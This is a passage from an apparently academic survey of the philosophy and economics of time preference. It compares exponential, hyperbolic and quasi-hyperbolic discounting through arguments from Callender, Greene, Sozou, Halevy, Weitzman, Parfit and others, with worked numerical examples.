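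A possible answer is that the arrival of the moment is itself a relevant change. Simone Galperti and Bruno Strulovici argue that people experience present consumption with their senses but only imagine future consumption. Callender takes this as a reason not to require the two to match. This reason applies better to food or effort than to a $100 payment that the person will spend later.

Webb's 2026 paper formulates a kind of consistency that allows tastes to change. Webb has in mind a public office whose holders change while its discount rates stay the same. Office-holders may disagree about which outcomes are better, so Webb compares intervals of time by asking in which of two periods an improvement would be better. Office-holders who use the same discount function give the same answer, whatever they count as an improvement.

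For example, suppose the office uses the hyperbolic function with k = 0.25 per week. In week 0, the office-holder prefers an improvement that starts in week 12 and lasts a week and a half to one that starts in week 10 and lasts a week. In week 10, their successor prefers the one-week improvement, because it starts immediately. Webb shows that a constant discount rate is the only kind under which such rankings of intervals never change as time passes. The constant 2 percent a year that the US Office of Management and Budget currently suggests meets this condition. The British government's rates do not, because they fall from 3.5 percent to 3 percent for delays of more than 30 years and to 2.5 percent for delays of more than 75.

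One can ask people to discount consistently without asking them to keep the same tastes. Webb's theorem identifies the principle behind a constant discount rate, but someone who doubts that earlier preferences have authority over later ones can doubt this principle too.

### Pure and impure time preferences

Callender draws his support for time invariance from philosophers who think that time by itself is no reason to care more or less about something. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who sees a person's present and future "nearly at the same distance". Henry Sidgwick thought that my feelings next year should matter as much to me as my feelings next minute, if I could be equally sure of them. John Rawls agreed, but allowed people to consider that a later good is less certain or that they may enjoy it less.

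Philosophers call a time preference pure if it depends only on when something happens, and impure if the date matters because of something else. Wanting a carnation at 18 because that is when the school dance is would be an impure preference, and nobody thinks it irrational. On the usual reading, only pure time preferences are arbitrary.

Callender doubts that we can separate pure time preference from allowances for ageing and death. When he was young, he never filled the tank of his unreliable car, because he did not expect the car to last long enough to use the fuel. People make similar allowances for their own ageing and death in almost every decision about the future. Ageing depends on the increase of entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder that gives time its direction, so a world in which time passes and nobody ages may be physically impossible. To find a pure time preference,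 we have to imagine someone who does not age or know that life is finite, and Callender does not see why that person's preferences should be a standard for ours.

He applies the same reasoning to time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when everything moves to a later date. Moving everything, including birthdays, wars and the person's age, only renames the years. If anything stays in place, something that matters may have changed.

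In *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, Miller, Norton and Latham agree with Callender and add that people need records of the past to deliberate, and that such records exist only where entropy increases. They conclude that any being that makes decisions also ages, so rules for pure preferences would be useless to it.

They also doubt that experimenters can isolate pure preferences. When they and a colleague asked people to rate their agreement with statements about when they would like to eat a meal, most preferred their most disliked meal to be in the past. But when people answered with a slider running from yesterday to tomorrow, the vast majority put that meal in the future, along with their favourite one. Miller and colleagues suggest that moving the slider made people feel they could still avoid the bad meal.

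Greene replies in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that the argument from arbitrariness does not need pure preferences. Suppose someone chooses one cookie now over two tomorrow, partly because tomorrow's cookies are less certain and partly because they want a cookie sooner. The first reason is good, and we can still ask whether the second is. Similarly, if someone chooses a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give them food poisoning, the low price does not make the second reason sensible.

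In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Callender answers that reasons do not always add up like separate forces. He would rather not go to a baseball game across town because it is too far, but he minds the distance only because of the traffic. He would go if he could teleport there or if the ballpark were next door. His preference may not include any dislike of distance itself, and people who prefer not to wait may similarly not dislike delay itself.

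Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, makes two further replies. One is that an impure preference can also be arbitrary, if a person gives a relevant reason more weight than it deserves. For example, someone might take a free donut today because waiting is unpleasant, but greatly overestimate how unpleasant it would be.

The other is that a rule can hold even if we can't tell who breaks it. Smartt draws a comparison with John Broome's case of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can escape the charge of intransitivity by saying that staying at home is a different, more cowardly option when the alternative is mountaineering. We may not be able to check whether he sees it that way, but this does not make intransitive preferences rational. If there is a fact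 about what a person prefers and why, a rule about preferences applies to it.

Smartt and Greene show that Callender's doubts about purity do not refute the rule against arbitrary preferences, though the doubts do weaken the case for using it to judge real people. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 discounts a reward by 20 percent over the first week of delay, and no experiment has determined how much of that comes from nearness alone. Greene accepts this but still thinks it plausible that nearness influences people, perhaps because they evolved to use it as a rough guide to probability.

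Another defence of discounting is that pure time preferences exist but are not irrational. If two performances of an opera are equally good, a person has to pick one, and may as well pick the earlier. Lowry and Peterson (2016) argue in *Pure Time Preference* that the values of two equally valuable options cancel out, and so do not give a person a reason to be indifferent. This may justify using time to break a tie, but it does not explain why someone may take an earlier $100 over a later $110.

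Katie Steele defends exponential discounting without separating pure from impure preferences. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, she assumes that the discount function is time invariant and puts whatever depends on the calendar date into the utility function, as Strotz did with the value of champagne on a birthday. Callender likes this proposal because it leaves only preferences that change as the present moves, the ones that worry people.

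On this proposal, though, the person who discounts hyperbolically by calendar date counts as an exponential discounter, because we can write their value for a reward as δ^t times a utility that varies with the date. This works for any δ, so the person's choices do not determine the discount rate. The claim that rational discounting must be exponential then means little more than that preferences should not reverse as time passes.

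### The argument from temporal neutrality

In *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting*, Callender derives both conditions from temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of an event in a life has no importance in itself. He uses the philosopher John McTaggart's 1908 distinction between tensed and tenseless descriptions. Tensed descriptions place an event in the past, present or future, and stop being true as time passes. Tenseless descriptions give an event's date or its order relative to other events, and stay true. If tensed position does not matter, a person's ranking of two rewards should not change just because the present has moved, which is time consistency. If tenseless position does not matter, the ranking should not change when we move the choice and both rewards to other dates, which is time invariance. The two conditions together imply stationarity,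 so the argument does not need a trader.

Tensed neutrality distinguishes exponential from hyperbolic discounters. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, gives the example of someone who hates cleaning the gutters and whose discount function is 1/(1 + t), with t in days. They dislike cleaning them today twice as much as cleaning them tomorrow. They dislike cleaning them in 365 days only 1.003 times as much as in 366 days, but once the 365 days have passed, the ratio between those two days will be 2. For an exponential discounter, the ratio never changes.

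Tenseless neutrality rules out all discounting, because "earlier" and "later" are themselves tenseless positions. If they have no importance, a person should not prefer $100 in week 10 to $100 in week 11, and the only acceptable discount function is D(t) = 1, which is time-invariant. To allow a positive exponential rate, Callender has to treat calendar dates as arbitrary but the distance between two rewards as significant. He points out that economists assume some discounting is necessary to keep future outcomes from swamping present ones. That is a reason to want a positive rate, but it does not show that distance in time is less arbitrary than a date.

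Callender acknowledges that his argument does not lead to a discount rate of zero, and proposes a stronger condition, strict temporal neutrality, that would. The formula he gives for it is too weak to do this. It requires that if x and y are equally good on one date, they are equally good on any other date. A hyperbolic discounter also satisfies it, because outcomes that arrive on the same date have the same weight.

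His example requires more, because someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer it if the blue car arrives today and the red one in a hundred years. In general, the two outcomes may arrive on different dates, and changing either date must not affect their ranking. Since any outcome is as good as itself on the same date, it must then be equally good on every date, which rules out all discounting.

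Temporal neutrality also applies to the past. In an example by Derek Parfit, a patient wakes up in hospital without knowing whether they had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter one tomorrow. Many people would rather learn that the long operation is over, but someone who is neutral between past and future pain should prefer the shorter one.

Callender, following Hedden, notes that exponential discounting gives a worse answer if we extend it to the past. A function that halves the weight of an event for each month of delay doubles it for each month since the event, so a headache two months ago would count four times as much as one today. Economists usually ignore the past because nobody can choose it. Miller and colleagues report an experiment in which people on average cared more about near events than distant ones, in both the past and the future. But large groups of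 participants had no preference or the opposite one, and a person's preferences about the past did not predict their preferences about the future.

### The view that the only rational rate is zero

Sidgwick and Rawls thought it was a mistake to discount future well-being at all. W. S. Jevons wrote in 1871 that future pleasures and pains should affect us as strongly as present ones, apart from their uncertainty. Frank Ramsey, who helped develop the mathematics of discounting, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Greene quotes Broome's point that one can consistently discount commodities, for instance because money earns interest, while giving equal weight to well-being at every date. However, no ordinary interest rate would justify refusing an extra 10 percent for a week's wait.

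Greene objects that Callender uses the philosophers' argument to support exponential discounting, which that argument contradicts. Rawls argued that people should not discount at all, not that they should discount at a constant rate. Greene also asks why one person must always keep to the same rate if different people may rationally discount at different rates.

The fifth step of Callender's reconstruction has the same problem. Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms include impatience, which requires a person to prefer receiving a positive amount sooner. Someone who follows Rawls violates this axiom because they are indifferent between $100 in week 10 and $100 in week 11, other things being equal. Anyone who appeals to Rawls for time invariance and then assumes impatience needs to explain why he was wrong about impatience.

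If the only rational discount rate is zero, both discounters err when they take $100 now over $110 in a week. But the exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 per week makes this mistake however far away the rewards are, while the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 chooses the $110 whenever both rewards are more than six weeks away. If the two must commit ten weeks in advance, only the hyperbolic discounter gets the larger sum. Greene gives the example of an early alarm, which the hyperbolic discounter sets and then ignores, and which the exponential discounter never sets. By this standard, the exponential discounter's only advantage is never changing their mind.

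Greene's own argument for a zero discount rate is that people who favour the near future prefer a worse life. They choose less pleasure overall, by their own estimate, only because some of it comes sooner. A defender of discounting can reply that such people also care about when pleasure comes, and accept less to have it sooner, just as someone might accept less to share it with a friend. Greene answers that nearness, unlike friendship, is an arbitrary thing to care about.

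This disagreement depends on whether we may criticise a single preference on its own. David Hume thought it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, and most economists have followed him in criticising only sets of preferences that conflict. In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Callender concludes that this approach can support exponential discounting at most, and that anyone who wants a discount rate of zero must give up Hume's view.

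Greene thinks that Hume's view does not support exponential discounting either. A person who prefers the $110 when asked in week 0 and the $100 when asked in week 10 never holds conflicting preferences at the same time, so someone who criticises only conflicting preferences should allow the change. In Greene's view, economists disliked discounting but had given up judging what people want, so they criticised inconsistency over time instead. On this account, exponential discounting is a compromise that neither side has reason to accept. The compromise makes sense only if a person's preferences at different times belong to a single set, which the exploitation argument tries to establish.

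A discount rate of zero has its own problems when time has no end. Suppose a reward starts at one unit of well-being and grows by one unit for every period a person waits, forever. A person who does not discount always does better by waiting one more period, so no date is best, and if they keep waiting they never collect anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 collects after eight or nine periods. Koopmans called a similar problem the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Greene accepts that this kind of problem may justify a very slight preference for the near future, but only for someone who lives forever.

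## Arguments that hyperbolic discounting can be rational

Most defenders of hyperbolic discounting argue that an accepted reason to discount, such as risk or interest, makes the discount rate fall with delay. A falling rate violates stationarity. Since any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, a defender must also give up time invariance or time consistency. If only time invariance is given up, the trader who charges twice cannot exploit the person. A defender who gives up time consistency has to explain why a person may reasonably plan to wait and then not wait.

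### A risk of unknown size

Someone who values promises at their expected payoff and doesn't mind waiting discounts exponentially if the risk that a promise will fail is constant. If the risk is λ per week, their discount factor D(t) is e^(−λt), the chance that the promise survives for t weeks. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked how this person should discount if they do not know λ.

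Sozou's person thinks small risks likelier than large ones. Their belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The chance that a promise survives for t weeks is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains that a deal that has lasted 80 months was probably a safe one, so it will probably last 100. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* compares the person to a lender who does not know a borrower's risk of default and must weight each possible risk by its probability.

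With k = 0.25 per week, Sozou's person gives the same answers in week 0 as the hyperbolic discounter in the running example. But if the promises are still good in week 10, the person has evidence that λ is lower than first expected. A promise with risk λ survives for s weeks with probability e^(−λs), so the density of λ after s weeks is proportional to e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λs) = e^(−λ(1/k + s)). This is still an exponential distribution, now with mean k/(1 + ks). The person therefore still discounts hyperbolically, but with a smaller k each week, like the person who discounts hyperbolically by calendar date.

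| Moment of choice | $100 in week 10, with updating | $110 in week 11, with updating | $100 in week 10, k fixed at 0.25 | $110 in week 11, k fixed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | $28.57 | $29.33 | $28.57 | $29.33 |
| Week 5 | $64.29 | $66.00 | $44.44 | $44.00 |
| Week 10 | $100 | $102.67 | $100 | $88 |

The person who updates keeps to the plan and takes the $110. Their preferences violate stationarity and time invariance but remain time consistent. The person who keeps k at 0.25 reverses because they ignore ten weeks of evidence. Sozou's model therefore justifies the hyperbolic curve but not the reversal. According to Ahmed, Sozou overlooked this and concluded that the person's preferences would reverse.

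Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make the same criticism with an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax forms on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they want to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin say that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, since someone whose task has not gone away should discount less and be even more determined not to postpone it. This overstates the point, because in every row of the table the $110 is worth 1.027 times as much as the $100 to the person who updates, so the preference stays equally strong.

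Saito concludes that changing risk combined with ordinary expected utility cannot explain dynamic inconsistency, although psychologists and biologists often explain it this way. Explaining reversals by risk requires something more, such as the extra weight on certainty in Halevy's later account.

### How much doubt the argument needs

The result does not depend on Sozou's particular distribution. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, separates a person's discounting into a weight for time itself and a chance of survival. He proves that a person who updates correctly is time consistent exactly when the weight for time is exponential, however the chance of survival falls. If δ is the exponential discount factor and S(t) is the chance of surviving to date t, the weight at moment s on a reward at date t is δ^(t − s) × S(t)/S(s). This is proportional to δ^t S(t), so the person is discounting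 by calendar date. Someone whose weight for time is itself hyperbolic is time inconsistent even if they update correctly.

In Halevy's simplest example, people always keep some promises and never keep the rest. Suppose someone thinks a promise has a one-in-eight chance of being worthless. As in the earlier example with these odds, they take $100 now over a promise of $110, but prefer $110 in week 11 to $100 in week 10. If the $100 is available in week 10, they know the promise is good, so they value the $110 in full and wait for it.

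If a stranger makes a new promise in week 10 to pay $110 a week later, the person has no evidence about the stranger and may reasonably take $100 in cash instead. Choosing cash in both weeks is not a preference reversal, because the two offers of $110 are different promises. An experimenter who makes new offers on each visit could mistake this for the behaviour of someone who never updates.

The argument also requires people to have strong doubts about being paid. With linear utility, a person who discounts only because of these doubts prefers $100 today to $110 next week when k is above 0.1, an expected risk of more than 10 percent a week. At k = 0.25, they think a promise has a 7 percent chance of still being good after a year. Few students promised money by their own university can believe this. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's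 account into two assumptions that experimenters can test separately. The first is that people's estimate of the chance of payment falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that they value the reward at its size times that chance, which rules out any dislike of waiting itself.

Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat doubt about whether a promised reward will arrive as an addition to time preference, and show that an exponential discounter with such doubts can look hyperbolic to an experimenter. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often when they had more reason to trust the person promising the reward. Halevy suggests that people may apply a rule from everyday life, where promises often aren't kept, to experiments where they are.

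The risk of death is harder to use because it rises with age after about 14. Halevy therefore supposes that people differ in frailty, which multiplies their risk at every age, and don't know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence that they are robust. If their belief about their frailty follows an exponential distribution, this evidence outweighs ageing only if the annual risk they expect at the start is greater than the rate at which risk grows, which is 8.7 percent a year if risk doubles every eight years. A healthy young adult's risk of dying is far below this, so the model fits doubtful promises better than mortality.

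### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin's explanation involves uncertainty about when a reward will arrive as well as whether it will. They argue that natural selection gave animals and people urges that suit the situations they usually face, in which rewards often come earlier than expected.

Their example is a blackbird that can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and will probably be ripe on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 130 and will probably be ripe on day 20. As of day 0, each bush has a 4 percent chance of ripening on any given day before its likely date. Each day there is a 5 percent risk that crows strip the fruit first.

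On day 0 the raspberries have an expected value of 67.9 and the blackberries 75.3, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If neither bush has ripened by day 10, the expected values are 100 for the raspberries and 94.5 for the blackberries, so the bird should prefer the raspberries. The preference switches between days 7 and 8. Much of the blackberries' expected value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance shrinks with every day they stay unripe. The raspberries lose the same chance, but it added less to their expected value because they were due sooner and are worth less.

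An observer who knew only the likely ripening dates would record a dynamic reversal. But the bird gains by switching, and on day 0 it could have planned to change bushes if nothing ripened within a week. It violates time consistency only if we treat the likely date as the actual one.

This argument explains the urge to take the earlier reward better than it justifies acting on it. If the dates are certain, as with $100 in week 10 and $110 in week 11, neither payment can arrive early, so someone who follows the urge makes a mistake by their own standards. Dasgupta and Maskin accept this, and point out that pigeons in experiments learn to commit themselves in advance and that people put their Christmas savings in accounts they cannot easily empty.

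The explanation also depends on how the two rewards' chances of arriving early compare. If only the sooner reward could arrive early during some period, a period in which it didn't arrive would make it less attractive, and the bird's preference could move the other way.

### Interest rates that nobody can predict

Interest is another ordinary reason to discount money. If the interest rate is certain to be 4 percent a year, compounded continuously, a dollar in a century is worth 1.8 cents now. Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent for the whole century. The dollar is then worth 36.8 cents at 1 percent and 0.1 cents at 7 percent, or 18.4 cents on average. That is ten times as much as before, although the average rate is still 4 percent.

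The discount rate implied by these averages starts at 4 percent and falls to about 1 percent after a century, because by then nearly all of the expected value comes from the low-interest case. The economist Martin Weitzman concluded in 1998 that one should discount the far future at the lowest possible rate.

Real interest rates fluctuate, and Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational*, assume that future one-period rates are uncertain. In their model, as Said describes it, the rate follows a geometric random walk, rising or falling by a random percentage in each period. A distant dollar keeps much of its value only if the rate stays low nearly all the time. The chance that a random walk stays below a given level for T periods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, much more slowly than any exponential. In the long run, the discount function therefore resembles a generalised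 hyperbola with an exponent of one half.

Said reports that Newell and Pizer (2003) compared models of US bond rates in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and found that a geometric random walk fitted best. This supports hyperbolic discounting only over long delays. The current rate is known and next month's will be close to it, so a person should discount almost exponentially over short delays. The argument is therefore relevant to climate policy, but it doesn't justify refusing $110 next week in favor of a smaller sum today.

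Someone who discounts in this way violates stationarity. Their ranking of two distant payments can also change as the interest rate changes, but only in response to new information. If they decide in advance what to do at each possible rate, they have no reason to depart from the plan later.

Uncertainty about the morally correct discount rate works differently from uncertainty about the market rate. Suppose an official thinks the correct rate is either 1 or 7 percent and averages the two discount functions. The passing of twenty years is no evidence that the correct rate is 1 percent, whereas in Sozou's model the survival of a promise is evidence that its risk is low. The official therefore has the same doubts as before and applies the same falling schedule from the new date. Halevy, citing Omar Azfar, notes that Weitzman's framework leads to time-inconsistent choices for this reason.

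### Groups whose members disagree

Averaging different people's exponential discount functions also produces a falling discount rate, as with Alcalá's couple. Anchugina and colleagues repeat Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv's example of a two-person household. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8, and the household chooses whichever option gives the higher sum of their discounted utilities.

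- Ten units of utility each today are worth 10 + 10 = 20, and fifteen each tomorrow are worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5. The household takes the ten.
- Ten units each tomorrow are worth 5 + 8 = 13, and fifteen each the day after are worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35. The household plans to wait for the fifteen.

The household shows a static reversal although neither member does. The same thing happens in any group that averages different exponential functions. The group's discount rate at delay t is the average of its members' rates, weighted by each member's share of the group's remaining value. Impatient members' shares shrink fastest, so the average moves towards the patient members' rates. Anchugina and colleagues prove that the group's rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the members' rates, weighted in the same way. The household's rate starts at 46 percent a day and initially falls by 5.5 percentage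 points a day. It would stay constant only if both members had the same rate.

If people in a large population discount exponentially, at rates that are exponentially distributed with mean k, their average discount function is 1/(1 + kt). The integral is the same as Sozou's, with people in place of possible risks. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) derives the generalised hyperbola from gamma distributions, a broader family. Anchugina and colleagues show that a group of hyperbolic discounters with k values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 eventually discounts as if k were 0.016, their harmonic mean, whereas a group of exponential discounters eventually discounts at the rate of its most patient member.

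If the household gives both members an equal say every day, its preferences are time invariant but not time consistent. Today it plans to wait for the fifteen units, but tomorrow it takes the ten. The trader who charges twice could therefore exploit it, even though neither member has changed their mind.

Alcalá's rule of rescaling each member's weight over time would preserve the plan, but it would reduce Constantine's say from 50 percent to 38 percent after a day and to less than 1 percent after ten. A group may reasonably prefer reconsidering its plans to letting its most patient member eventually decide everything. This argument is about fairness between people, though, and it does not easily apply to one person.

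Some psychologists think of a person as a kind of group, with one impatient and one patient decision-making system. Ahmed agrees that this could explain why people discount hyperbolically, but he argues that it would not make the discounting rational, because the trades that exploit such a person leave each system worse off by its own standards.

### Falling rates for public projects

The British government applies these arguments by using discount rates that fall from 3.5 to 3 to 2.5 percent. If each rate applies only to the years within its band, a benefit of £1 billion in a century is worth £51 million today. It would be worth £32 million at a constant 3.5 percent, and £138 million at the constant 2 percent used in the United States. So a government can also give the far future more weight by using a lower constant rate instead of a declining one.

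A falling schedule of discount rates makes reversals possible. Suppose the government can choose between a benefit of £100 million in year 40 and one of £138 million in year 50. Today it discounts the ten years between them at 3 percent, so the later benefit is worth £102.7 million in year 40, and the government plans for the later benefit. Twenty years later, both dates are near enough that the 3.5 percent rate applies. The later benefit is then worth only £97.8 million in year 40, and a government that applies the same schedule from that date would switch to the earlier benefit.

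Webb also gives a condition that would justify using the same schedule when officials with different values succeed one another. The condition, which Webb calls time tradeoff invariance, concerns how the officials rank periods of time. If an official in week 0 would rather have an improvement during the coming week than between weeks 2 and 3.5, their successor in week 10 must prefer an improvement during the coming week to one between weeks 12 and 13.5. Webb proves that, given some basic axioms, this condition holds exactly when all officials apply the same discount function to delays, each with their own utility function.

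The British and American schedules both satisfy this condition, but only the American one meets Webb's stricter condition for a constant rate. Each official in Webb's model evaluates the future by their own values, as if they would hold office forever.

Webb's theorem identifies the principle that a government accepts when it adopts a fixed schedule of discount rates, but the usual arguments for falling rates do not clearly support that principle. If discount rates fall because future interest rates are uncertain, the government should revise the schedule as it learns those interest rates. If they fall because citizens disagree, the government has to choose between giving everyone a fresh and equal say each year and keeping to the original plan. Webb also notes the argument that falling rates match what experimenters find in people. But experimenters have also found that some of this pattern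 comes from doubt about payment and mistakes in valuing delayed rewards, which a government has no reason to copy.

*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* raises the possibility of dropping the time-consistency requirement for public discounting, as financial markets do. It also suggests treating the risk of a catastrophe as a lender treats the risk of default, by including it in a project's expected payoff instead of the discount rate. A falling risk of catastrophe would then not justify a falling discount rate.

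### Caring less about a less connected self

These arguments all concern uncertainty or disagreement, but Derek Parfit gave a reason for one person to discount well-being they are certain to receive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that my special reason to care about my future self comes from how that self relates to me psychologically. Connectedness is the number of direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, lasting character traits, and intentions that the person later acts on. Continuity holds when a chain of strongly connected stages joins the two times. Continuity either holds or does not, but connectedness usually weakens with time, so Parfit concluded that I can reasonably care less about my more distant future.

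To find the discount function this would produce, Ahmed supposes in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that each link has a constant chance of breaking, and that some kinds of link last longer than others. In his example, Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day, and gives the two equal weight. Her concern for herself after T days is then ½ × 0.5^T + ½ × 0.8^T. This is the discount function of Constantine and Patience's household, with memories replacing Constantine and character traits replacing Patience.

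A day's delay reduces value by 35 percent if it starts now, 32 percent if it starts tomorrow and 28 percent if it starts the day after. Ahmed compares Alice to a lump of polonium and uranium. The lump loses atoms quickly at first because polonium decays fast, then more slowly as the slow-decaying uranium becomes a growing share of what is left.

Alice can lose well-being by acting on these weights. Suppose she expects 60 units on Tuesday and 60 on Wednesday.

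1. On Monday, a unit on Wednesday is worth 0.685 units on Tuesday to her. She accepts an offer of 20 more units on Wednesday for 13.5 fewer on Tuesday, which leaves her with 46.5 and 80.
2. On Tuesday, a unit on Wednesday is worth only 0.65 units today. She gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 13.1 more today, and ends up with 59.6 and 60.

She is worse off on Tuesday and no better off on Wednesday. The loss here is small, but in Ahmed's own illustration, which uses much more extreme weights, Alice goes from 60 units on each of two days to 50. He considers such inefficiency at least a reason to call her discounting irrational, and notes that foresight would not prevent it.

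Updating keeps the preferences of the person in Sozou's model consistent over time, but not Alice's. That person is unsure of a single risk and learns about it as time passes. Alice already knows how fast each kind of link breaks, and every day she forms new memories to replace those she has lost. On Tuesday, her links to the future are again half quick to break and half slow, so she discounts just as she did on Monday. She satisfies time invariance (which Ahmed calls "stationarity") but violates stationarity (which he calls "delay-consistency"), so she also violates time consistency.

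Ahmed considers whether Alice could avoid exploitation by caring about continuity. If she gives it a fixed weight alongside connectedness, her discount rate falls to zero because continuity never weakens, and she remains exploitable. If she instead weights her future by the chance that she will still be continuous with herself, her discounting may be exponential. But this gives no reason to discount well-being that she is certain to receive, which is what Parfit wanted to justify.

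A defender of Parfit could reject one of two premises, the first of which is time invariance. If Alice discounted hyperbolically by calendar date, she would become more patient as she aged, and nobody could exploit her. Ahmed replies that her age seems irrelevant to how much she should care about next week. Her age also plays no part in Parfit's argument, since she may be as closely connected to her near future in January as in June.

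The second premise is that psychological links break at different rates, and that these rates are known. Most people don't know how fast their memories and traits will fade, and might assume that connectedness falls by a constant proportion each day. Ahmed answers that Parfit was describing how people ought to care about the future, so his principle should also apply to someone who knows the rates. Alice only needs to expect her character traits to outlast her everyday memories.

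Another reply takes Parfit's view more literally. If Tuesday's Alice is only partly the same person as Monday's for the purposes of concern, her two trades resemble those of two people with different interests who undo each other's decisions. We don't usually call either person irrational in such a case. But both would gain from agreeing not to trade, which gives Alice a reason to bind herself on Monday.

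### Looking forward

Galperti and Strulovici's contrast between felt and imagined consumption suggests another reason for present bias. If part of a person's well-being each week comes from looking forward to later weeks, a future pleasure counts several times before it arrives. In a simple model, this leads to quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Let u₀ be the utility of what the person consumes this week, and let W₁, W₂ and so on be their total well-being in later weeks. Suppose well-being this week is

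W₀ = u₀ + 0.792W₁ + 0.157W₂ + 0.031W₃ + …,

where the weight on well-being t weeks ahead is 4 × 0.198^t, and the same formula applies from every later week. Consumption two weeks from now affects W₀ in two ways. It contributes 0.157 directly, through W₂, and 0.792 × 0.792 = 0.627 through W₁, because next week the person will be looking forward to it. The total is 0.784. Working out the other weeks in the same way gives

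W₀ = u₀ + 0.792u₁ + 0.784u₂ + 0.776u₃ + …

These are the quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99. In general, if the weight on well-being t weeks ahead is γα^t, then β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = α(1 + γ).

With linear utility, this person prefers $110 in week 11 to $100 in week 10 in week 0, because either would be something to look forward to. In week 10 they can spend the $100 at once but can only look forward to the $110, which is worth $87 to them, so they take the $100. They satisfy time invariance because they use the same formula every week, but their reversal violates time consistency.

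The model makes exponential discounting look like a special case. If the person cared directly only about next week's well-being, the formula would be W₀ = u₀ + δW₁, and repeated substitution would give the exponential weights 1, δ, δ² and so on. An exponential discounter of this kind cares about the week after next only because next week's self will care about it. Caring directly about one's well-being further ahead makes preferences reverse in this model, but it does not seem irrational.

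A critic can answer that the model overcounts pleasure, counting it once when it happens and again for each week of looking forward to it. The defense therefore depends on the anticipation being a real experience. But someone who knows that they will take the $100 in week 10 cannot enjoy looking forward to the $110, so the plan to wait loses part of its value once they foresee breaking it.

Strong anticipation can also make people too patient. If γ = 1 and α = 0.6, the weights on the next four weeks are 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037, so a pleasure four weeks away is worth more than the same pleasure now. This person would keep putting off their best experiences, which violates the impatience axiom that Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorems require.
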